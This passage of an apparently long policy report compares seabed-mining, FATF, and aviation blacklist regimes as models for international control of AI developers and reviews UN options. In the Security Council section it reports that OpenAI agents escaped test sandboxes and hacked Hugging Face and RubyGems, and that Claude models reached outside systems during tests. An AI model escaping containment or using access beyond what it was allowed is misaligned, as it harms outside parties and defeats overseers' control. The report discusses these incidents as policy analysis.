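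The act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed. It treats nodules much like fish in the open ocean, which anyone may catch although nobody owns the water. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that American delegates, who attend the ISA as observers, told its Assembly in July 2026 that the treaty's mining regime is "contractual in character" and binds only the states that joined. At the same session, Italy won a Council seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined the ISA.

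### The applications in Washington

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply under the 1980 act. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's Secretary-General, replied that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed permits, including those for international waters, and TMC USA applied within days.

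NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. TMC USA applied for both the next day. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that the company also enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of this area overlap with the seabed that NORI and TOML hold under ISA contracts.

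In May 2026 NOAA certified an application to explore a separate tract of about 122,000 square kilometres, but it didn't issue the licence, so the headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) is misleading. NOAA certifies an application after checking that it contains the required information and that, among other things, the company has the money and expertise for the work. An environmental review and public comments follow before NOAA can issue a licence.

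The mining application is at an earlier stage. NOAA found it complete in April and took comments until 19 October. NOAA then postponed its certification decision from the end of October to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company expects a final answer by the end of March 2027.

American courts could delay the project more than the ISA has. On 30 September two conservation groups sued over the May certification, arguing that NOAA had illegally withheld the application materials from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

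Other companies are following the same route. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its application to explore 147,368 square kilometres complete. The company does not yet have permission to explore either.

### The ISA's inquiry and the company's lawsuit

The ISA cannot order NOAA to reject an application, but it can question its own contractors. In July 2025 its Council asked for an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaching their obligations. Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them replied that nothing had put them at risk of a breach, and two added that the inquiry was unlawful.

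The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) rejected that objection in March. It reminded contractors that they must act in good faith, accept the Authority's control over seabed activities and prevent unlawful acts by people working for them. The Commission also singled out two contractors for "specific attention" but did not name them publicly.

A difficult question in the inquiry is whether NORI can breach its contract through the actions of its sister company, TMC USA, in Washington. Greenpeace International (2026) argues that it can, because the subsidiaries share managers and TMC USA seems to have used data gathered under the ISA contracts. The overlap is evidence of coordination, but the companies are legally separate, and the ISA has not yet made a finding.

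At the end of May 2026 NORI and TOML sued the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, complaining that it had singled them out without notice or explanation. Oceanographic Magazine's *Deep-sea mining firms sue ISA to block investigation* reports TOML's argument that the designation made it harder to raise private investment. A company suing over its reputation has reason to exaggerate the damage, but the complaint suggests that flagging can worry a company before any penalty follows.

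On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the ISA to follow due process and to give the companies enough information about the procedure and its questions to respond properly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) points out that this was the Chamber's first dispute of this kind, and that contractors can now challenge the ISA early in an investigation. But Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) emphasises that the Chamber did not suspend the inquiry. The Chamber has yet to decide the case itself.

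Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, which was due to expire that week, for five years. Many governments wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and France, Germany and others said the extension would not limit later action. Greenpeace International said the decision risked showing that aggressive lawsuits let companies avoid consequences. That is possible, but the Commission had found that NORI met the criteria for renewal, and a refusal based on an unfinished inquiry would probably have broken the Chamber's order.

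The Council gave the Commission until the end of its July 2027 session to provide the information the Chamber had ordered. By then NOAA may already have issued a mining permit.

### Other ways to put pressure on the company

The exploration contracts are the ISA's most direct leverage over the group. They keep other ISA contractors out of the areas that TMC USA wants to mine, so losing them could invite competing claims. An American licence gives no protection against a Chinese company with an ISA contract. But cancelling the contracts would end the ISA's legal power over NORI and TOML, so threatening to cancel them might be more effective than doing so. The next such decision is whether to extend TOML's contract, which expires in January 2027.

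Nauru and Tonga could also press the companies they sponsor, but so far they have done more to protect those companies than to restrain them. The treaty requires both governments to help the ISA secure compliance and bars them from joining any agreement that departs from the common heritage principle. The Commission recommended asking them about any such agreements and about how they would keep their contractors within the rules. However, Greenpeace International says both governments' sponsorship agreements now provide for payments to them if TMC USA starts mining. Nauru also supported NORI's extension and complained about how the ISA had treated it in the court case.

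The company's partners may be more exposed than the company itself, because their home countries are ISA members and could restrict them under national law. Allseas, a Dutch-Swiss offshore engineering firm, is a subcontractor and one of the largest shareholders. Greenpeace International has asked the ISA to examine Allseas's links to another contractor, Blue Minerals Jamaica. Korea Zinc, a South Korean refiner, bought a stake in The Metals Company in 2025, and a Japanese smelter has processed a trial batch of the company's nodules. In July 2026 campaigners were still urging members to restrict such firms, and suggested asking the Chamber whether the ISA could keep a blacklist of companies.

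The ISA has less influence over buyers and insurers. BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI pledged in 2021 not to use deep-sea minerals until the environmental risks were better understood, but in response to campaigners rather than an ISA ruling. An insurer could refuse to cover a mining ship, and a port or smelter could refuse its cargo. These refusals are untested because there is no commercial cargo yet. They could matter a good deal, since the company is still looking for processing plants in the United States or abroad.

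Investors do not seem deterred by the ISA's warnings. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 13% on the morning of 9 November after it announced NOAA's mid-December timetable. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the warnings have not cut the company off from the stock market.

### Do the seabed rules bind a country that never joined?

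A treaty cannot bind the United States without its consent, but a rule in the treaty may bind it as customary law if states generally follow the rule and believe the law requires them to. In 1969 the International Court of Justice said that a treaty rule can become custom if it is suited to being a general rule and has wide support, including from the states most affected. The Court held that a rule for dividing the continental shelf did not bind West Germany, which had signed but not ratified the treaty containing it.

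The argument for binding the United States starts before UNCLOS, in 1970, when the UN General Assembly declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Almost every state has since joined UNCLOS. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially outside the ISA, and most governments that spoke on the issue in July 2026 described the ISA's authority as exclusive.

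Several arguments support the American position. States that follow a treaty may simply be keeping their promises to each other, which is weak evidence that outsiders are bound. The lack of mining may be due more to its cost than to any sense of legal obligation. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also passed their own seabed mining laws in the early 1980s, so some of the states most affected did not then accept an ISA monopoly, though their later membership weakens this point. The United States can also claim to be a persistent objector, a state that escapes a new customary rule by opposing it consistently while it forms, but its 1970 vote makes that claim harder to sustain.

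The ban on owning the seabed is probably customary law, and the 1980 act is written to comply with it. The duty to get a licence from the ISA is much harder to derive from custom because it depends on an organisation with its own members, votes and fees. But if the ban on ownership also covers taking the minerals, as many ISA members believe, the United States may be unable to license mining lawfully even if it has no duty to apply to the ISA.

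In July 2026 Carvalho proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether non-appropriation has become customary law, and whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the treaty. These questions were more cautious than Carvalho's flat warning in 2025. Russia supported the request and China did so in principle, but Britain, Australia and others wanted more discussion, so the Assembly postponed the request to 2027. An opinion could not bind the United States, but it could give Japan or South Korea a firmer legal reason to refuse the nodules.

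Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, sets aside the ownership question and argues that customary international law still requires the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental harm in advance. The evidence includes American practice and US obligations under a 1958 treaty on the high seas. Mining stirs up plumes of sediment that drift beyond the licensed area, so the American government can't treat the damage as a purely domestic matter. This argument is stronger than the one for the ISA's monopoly, but it supports careful regulation more than a ban.

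### What changes when the site is an AI laboratory

The ISA's claim depends on the seabed lying outside every state. An AI laboratory in California or Hangzhou is on its host's territory, so the host can license it without relying on any freedom of the high seas. An international agency that claimed exclusive authority over AI training would have no equivalent of the common heritage principle to rely on, and would be seeking control over buildings, companies and workers that international law already places under the host's authority.

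Mathlouthi's argument applies better to AI, because a duty to prevent serious harm abroad doesn't depend on who owns the place where the harm begins. The duty could therefore cover a training run as well as a sediment plume.

The ISA also had some leverage over The Metals Company because the firm had wanted ISA contracts long before the American route became attractive. An AI agency would have to create that kind of dependence, perhaps by controlling access to members' markets. It would also need working rules early. American delegates used the ISA's slow rule-making to defend their own system, and a developer told to wait for a licence that the agency could not yet issue would have a similar excuse within months.

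## Financial and aviation blacklists

Warnings from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, do seem to keep investors away, unlike the seabed authority's warnings. FATF cannot fine a bank or freeze an account, so the damage comes from banks and investors who become more careful after reading its lists. In aviation, the EU goes further and bans unsafe foreign airlines, but only from its own airspace.

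### How a country gets onto FATF's lists

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. Lawfare, a legal and security website, calls it a "soft law" mechanism whose members take part voluntarily. FATF has about forty members, including the United States and China, and nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries. But under FATF's procedures, a country that belongs to none of these bodies, or that holds back its evaluation report, becomes subject to review for that reason alone.

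Every few years, officials from other countries carry out a mutual evaluation of a country. They grade its laws against FATF's 40 Recommendations and separately use eleven outcomes to judge whether its system works in practice. The government can comment on drafts, but once the report reaches the plenary, the meeting of all members, changing it takes a consensus. This makes it hard for the government to overturn the assessors' findings, whereas the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule lets a producing country block the listing of a chemical.

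A country comes under closer review if it receives at least fifteen poor ratings on the Recommendations or "low" ratings on at least six of the eleven outcomes. It normally gets a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks the country's senior politicians to commit to it. A government that commits goes on the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. A government that refuses, or makes too little progress, risks a harsher public statement and eventually the black list. Every grey-listed government has therefore agreed to its action plan, but under threat of these harsher measures.

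Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list in October 2024 and promised better bank supervision and more investigations. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF decided in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan, which allowed an inspection visit to go ahead. FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. That left 18 countries and territories on the grey list and three on the black list: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

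### What banks do with the lists

Grey-listing a country doesn't oblige banks to drop customers there. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' duties come from American law and that FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. But a New York bank that moves dollars for a bank in Abidjan has to consider how well Côte d'Ivoire polices money laundering, and mistakes can be expensive. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without promptly reporting it. If the Abidjan bank's account earns little, the New York bank may close it because that is cheaper than checking it, a practice bankers call de-risking.

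The FACT Coalition, an advocacy group, describes banks as "unofficial market enforcers" of FATF's findings. Banks do play that role, but much of their caution probably comes from fear of American regulators, which matters when the country under review is the United States.

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, began with 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81, including 28 that FATF had grey-listed. The study compares capital inflows in the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it with inflows at other times.

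Capital inflows also depend on many other things, such as American interest rates and credit ratings. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables, counting variations and combinations, so they used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso. It separately selects the variables that best predict capital inflows and those that best predict grey-listing. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect of grey-listing while controlling for both sets.

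Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. The study uses quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in each quarter around the listing. The estimate falls to 4.8% when the window covers one quarter on either side of the listing and rises to 8.2% when it covers four. Listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations, but the result held when Kida and Paetzold resampled the data to give them more weight.

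Most of the earlier studies they review found less of an effect. Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) found no consistent effect on net bank flows across 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) used monthly records from SWIFT, the bank messaging network. They found that the rest of the world sent a country 7–10% fewer payments after it was listed, but the country's outgoing payments did not change consistently.

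*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It tries to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks and investors had already done during the evaluation, so its estimate should be lower than the IMF's. Even so, the IMF estimate looks high, because countries often reach the grey list when other things are going wrong, and no set of controls captures all of them.

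### Lawful customers and cosmetic reforms

De-risking also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, such as charities and migrants sending wages home. FATF says banks should judge risk case by case, and in its October 2026 statement on Myanmar it asked that extra checks not disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances. But the bank pays the fine if it misjudges a customer, so its compliance officers have little reason to rely on this guidance. The harm can also outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries regained only 40–70% of the lost inflows after FATF removed them from the list, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

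Governments may also respond to being listed in ways that do little against crime. Just Security's *Financial Action Task Force* argues that listings over terrorist financing lead governments to suppress civil society more often than to make real reforms. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

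As safeguards, FATF grades results as well as laws and sends at least five reviewers to a country before removing it from the list. But their visit normally lasts two days, which is probably too short to learn whether prosecutors are doing their jobs. The studies of capital flows don't show this either, because they measure the financial pressure on a country and not the amount of money laundering.

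### Rich members and the American evaluation

None of the 22 countries and territories on FATF's June 2026 grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, was a FATF member. FATF has listed members before, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never a G7 country. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows associated with listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

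FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 in response to such complaints. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It leaves the UN's least developed countries alone unless its members agree that one poses a significant risk. FATF (2024) thought this could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Without some exemption, it might list most of the least developed countries, since 84% of the outcomes it has assessed there got a "low" grade, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

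Politics still limits what FATF can do about large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not listed the country despite Ukrainian requests. Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports that the February 2026 plenary again took no new decision on Russia. A public statement needs consensus, so a few members friendly to Russia can probably prevent one. The EU has put Russia on its own blacklist.

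FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. It rated nine of the eleven outcomes high or substantial, and found the country compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The two "low" grades were for supervising professions such as lawyers and estate agents, and for finding out who really owns companies (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). Company ownership was also graded low in 2016. FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, with three years to fix the main problems, but not on the grey list. In doing so it seems to have followed its own rules, although its members wrote them. The country had ten weak Recommendations and two low outcomes, well short of the fifteen and six that would have led to a referral.

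The American government meanwhile moved away from what FATF wanted. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, which would have answered much of the earlier criticism, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. In August 2026, five months after the assessors' visit, it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the data it already held on Americans, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). The assessors estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would now report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover.

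*The Financial Action Task Force*, a March 2026 article in Just Security, described FATF as an important remaining means of outside influence on the United States. The August rule suggests that this influence is weak. If the problems remain in late 2029, FATF can send a mission to meet ministers, then issue a formal statement and consider suspending American membership. But foreign banks could hardly cut off or restrict business with the United States, because they need dollars.

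### Safety audits in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Each party must recognise other parties' airworthiness certificates and crew licences if those documents meet the standards. If an audit shows that a country's certificates do not meet them, other governments have good legal grounds to turn its aircraft away.

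ICAO audits governments, not airlines. Its auditors check whether the national authority has the laws, inspectors and procedures to license pilots and certify carriers. They raise a "significant safety concern" if the authority lets an operator keep flying below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The government gets a short time to respond. If it doesn't solve the problem, ICAO cannot ground aircraft and can only alert the other member states and later the public.

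Other governments can block flights by a country's airlines, as Japan and South Korea did to Thailand in 2015. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) visited Thailand in January, and by the end of March both countries had blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO made its safety concern public in June. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and put its international airlines through certification again, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

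### The EU air safety list

In January 2004 a Flash Airlines charter flight crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the French passengers had no easy way of knowing. The EU responded with a common list of banned airlines, first published in 2006.

The European Commission decides which airlines go on the EU's blacklist, with advice from the EU's aviation safety agency and a committee of national experts. The Commission draws on ICAO audits, inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports and accident reports. The airline has a right to be heard, but neither it nor its government has a vote. In an emergency, an EU country can ban an airline immediately while the Commission considers a wider ban.

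The EU Air Safety List restricts airlines' access to the EU market but is only a warning elsewhere. *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?* (Delpero, 2026) explains that it also names airlines that don't fly to Europe. In June 2026 it had 154 airlines. The Commission can list a single carrier or every carrier certified in a country whose authority it doesn't trust. *EU updates Air Safety List* (European Commission, 2024) lists 100 airlines from 15 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 certified in Russia, and seven others banned for their own safety failings. A country-wide ban can include a well-run airline, but an unreliable regulator's certificates do little to show which airlines are well run.

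All of Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's aviation blacklist from 2006, but they could still fly outside Europe. In 2008 an Itek Air jet bound for Iran crashed near Bishkek, killing more than 60 people. Kyrgyz airlines did most of their business with Russia and nearby countries, so losing access to Europe may not have put enough pressure on the government to reform quickly. The government eventually made a serious effort to get the airlines off the list. Its aviation authority suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission removed every Kyrgyz carrier from the list, citing the country's progress in safety oversight.

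The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, cleared seven over the following years and removed the rest from its Air Safety List in 2018. International Airport Review's *European Commission removes all airlines from Indonesia from EU Air Safety List* adds that the threat of a ban motivates countries to fix problems early. This is plausible but hard to check, because a country that reforms in time never appears on the list.

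### Who would refuse an American AI company?

Blacklists work best when the target needs firms or markets outside its government's control, and when those outsiders lose little by refusing to deal with it. Europeans lose almost nothing by banning a Kyrgyz airline, since other airlines fly the same routes. Outsiders also need a reason to comply. Banks comply because regulators fine them if they don't, but no comparable penalty exists for buying from a dangerous AI developer, so governments would have to create one.

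Foreign regulators can act against a leading American company even without an international list, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's second fatal crash in five months, on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. China grounded it the next day, while the American regulator still considered it airworthy. The EU followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Fewer than 400 were in service worldwide, so most airlines could manage without them. Two crashes were also much easier to understand than a disputed AI safety test would be.

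For a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the firms that could do the most damage would also pay the most for doing it:

| Who might refuse | Effect on the developer | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies | Could halt training and services | Very high, since some are also investors in the developers |
| Chip manufacturers in Taiwan | Would cut off new chips, but not those already installed | Very high, since Taiwan also relies on American military support |
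| International banks | Would disrupt foreign payments | High if the United States retaliated, since they need dollars |
| European insurers | Probably modest, since the developer could insure itself or buy cover at home | Low |
| Foreign business customers | Lost revenue | Low if a good substitute is available |

Foreign customers are the most promising group to enforce a blacklist, but only if the list is narrow. If an international body listed OpenAI alone, a German manufacturer could switch to Anthropic or Google, probably within weeks. If the body listed every American developer because it distrusted American regulation, as the EU does with some countries' airlines, the manufacturer would be left mainly with Chinese models. Proposals to certify whole countries for AI safety would face the same problem.

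Refusal could also work against a Chinese developer's online services. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over data protection, and Italians had plenty of other chatbots to use. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish models that anyone can download, and a company can run its own copy without dealing with either developer.

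## The United Nations and AI: existing powers and American opposition

No UN body keeps a list of dangerous AI systems or developers. The Security Council could create one that every member state would have to enforce, but the United States and China could each veto it. The UN's two specialised AI bodies, both founded in 2025, can study and discuss the technology but cannot restrict anyone. For now, the UN can only publicly criticise an American or Chinese developer if that developer's government objects to stronger action.

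### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies and other interested groups.

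The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a named model helps novices make nerve agents, but could not tell governments to ban it. It is meant to assess existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand documents from a company.

Both bodies must also stay out of military matters. That boundary is hard to draw for frontier models, because a company may sell the same model to hospitals and a defence ministry. A host government could cite its own army's use of a model as grounds for keeping it out of the panel's reports.

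The host government can't veto what the AI panel writes, however. The AI resolution doesn't require governments to approve the text, whereas they approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, so a single oil exporter can hold up a sentence. Governments have more influence over whether the AI panel survives, because it relies on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly can reconsider its mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

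The United States did not call for a vote on the founding resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without one. In February 2026 it opposed the appointment of the 40 members but lost by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay on its side.

On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter rules. The warning was a form of flagging, and it came after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked another company. The Dialogue has a weaker role. It regularly produces little more than a summary by its two chairs, though in 2027 the chairs must also seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance.

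### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The hacked company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during similar tests.

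France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September, called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI in each of the previous three years, but this was the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, as cited by Stanciuc. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. France had also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to make statements, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

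Anthropic's Dario Amodei made more specific requests than the other company heads. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, and that governments answerable to their people should help shape them.

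Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted stronger measures. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. Governments would license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to carry liability insurance. The panel's annual report could not make such recommendations, but its members evidently can make them in a personal capacity.

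None of the three asked the Council to list or restrict a particular company, and neither did the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called for rigorous testing, government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against attacks. Britain wants to work towards a single set of global standards through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

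China and the United States, the two governments with the most to lose from outside control, differed in tone. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control superintelligence. Kratsios used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as President Trump had proposed the day before, rather than its usual meaning of AI much more capable than humans at almost everything.

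### The American case against a global regulator

American policy has barely changed in a year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him using almost the same words in February 2026 in India, where he was promoting American AI exports. Under President Biden, by contrast, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI, in March 2024.

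One of Kratsios's three main reasons is democratic accountability. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes the argument that elected American representatives should legislate for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. An American who dislikes a federal AI law can vote against the politicians who passed it, but has no similar way to remove a UN committee. This is a good argument about AI's effects inside the United States, but it is much weaker when an American company's AI agents break into computers in Australia, because Australians cannot vote in American elections.

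Another objection is that international officials know too little about AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The UN has few people who could judge a frontier model's safety tests, and a badly written limit might block useful systems while missing dangerous ones. But the nuclear agency's inspectors also had to learn their trade. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports Kratsios saying that the American government has worked with frontier labs on testing new capabilities. Governments can therefore learn if companies give them access.

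The last reason is innovation. Kratsios told the Council that the United States favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies need no approval before they build something, and that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. If AI speeds up medical research, delay would do real harm, some of it to poorer countries. Trump adds that the United States must win its rivalry with China. The innovation argument is strongest against a general licensing system like Bengio's. It is a weak objection to requiring reports of serious incidents, which would not slow anyone down much.

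The United States is open to some international dealings on AI. Kratsios thinks the UN is a suitable place to share best practices. Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments had discussed a possible mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Such an arrangement would cover the main host states with their specific consent, and neither would have to accept outsiders' judgement.

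### China's position and its proposed organisation

China has been more open to international cooperation than the United States, but has not accepted outside control of its developers. In 2023 it told the Council that AI must not become a "runaway horse". At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that China and the United States were both responsible for keeping AI under human control. China does regulate AI at home, including algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

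In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The Chinese government presented it mainly as a way to coordinate policy and share AI's benefits with developing countries. Those aims could attract many of the 118 states that belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives in 2024. The proposal did not give the organisation power to inspect or restrict a developer over its government's objection, and China would have little reason to add that power. If the organisation later warned that an OpenAI model was dangerous, the American government would probably dismiss the warning as an attack by a competitor.

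### How a proposal to list OpenAI or DeepSeek would fail

Suppose a member of the Security Council wanted every government to freeze OpenAI's assets until it had passed an outside safety inspection. The proposal would go through these steps:

1. The member asks for a meeting, which the United States cannot veto.
2. The member drafts a resolution. The Council has no sanctions committee for AI developers, so the draft has to declare a threat to the peace under Chapter VII. It must then either name OpenAI or create a committee that can.
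3. The Council votes. Even if the other fourteen members vote in favour, an American vote against defeats the draft. China could do the same for DeepSeek.
4. Even if the United States had allowed a committee to exist, it could block OpenAI's listing there.
5. After a veto, the General Assembly has to hold a debate within ten working days, under a rule it adopted in 2022. Any UN member can then discuss the evidence against OpenAI in public, so a proposal that is certain to fail can still serve as flagging.

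Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, the one provision that might help, requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. If Australia brought a formal dispute with the United States over OpenAI's agents, it could argue that the United States had to abstain. But the Council has mostly ignored this rule for decades, the United States would deny that there was a dispute, and any resolution would normally be only a recommendation.

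A host government might also turn against its own developer. Roytburg notes that Trump has boasted of having "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name, and that the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But such a government can act under its own laws and doesn't need the UN. Inviting the Security Council to regulate American companies would also set an awkward precedent.

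### Routes without a veto

The General Assembly can recommend almost anything, and no state has a veto there. A recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The Assembly could ask all 193 members to stop buying a named company's services until independent experts had tested those services, but each government would decide whether to comply.

In 1962 the Assembly responded to apartheid by asking its members to boycott South African goods and stop selling arms to the country. Many African and Asian governments took part, but South Africa's largest trading partners mostly kept trading with it, and the Security Council did not make an arms embargo compulsory until 1977. An AI boycott would face the same difficulty if Europe and Japan, which buy a great deal of American AI, did not join.

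There is little sign yet of a majority for anything so strong. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, plus the President of the European Commission. A two-thirds majority would require 129 votes if all UN members voted. The signatories asked governments only to "explore" creating an institution to set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not propose giving it the power to restrict a company.

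An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would carry more legal weight. The Assembly could ask what a state must do to prevent AI systems developed on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. The United States could argue its case before the Court but could not block the request. However, the opinion would address the duties of states, and the Court would be unlikely to rule on whether a particular OpenAI model was safe. The process would also be slow. The Assembly requested its climate opinion in March 2023 and received it in July 2025, and frontier developers would release several generations of models in a similar period.

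A public finding by the UN panel could come much sooner. The panel may add thematic briefs to its annual report, and its chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. A brief might compare how well leading models resist misuse, and a health ministry choosing between them could use it without waiting for a vote. The panel would have to rely mostly on what companies and outside researchers have published, so a secretive developer might escape criticism more easily than an open one.

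### What could Australia claim?

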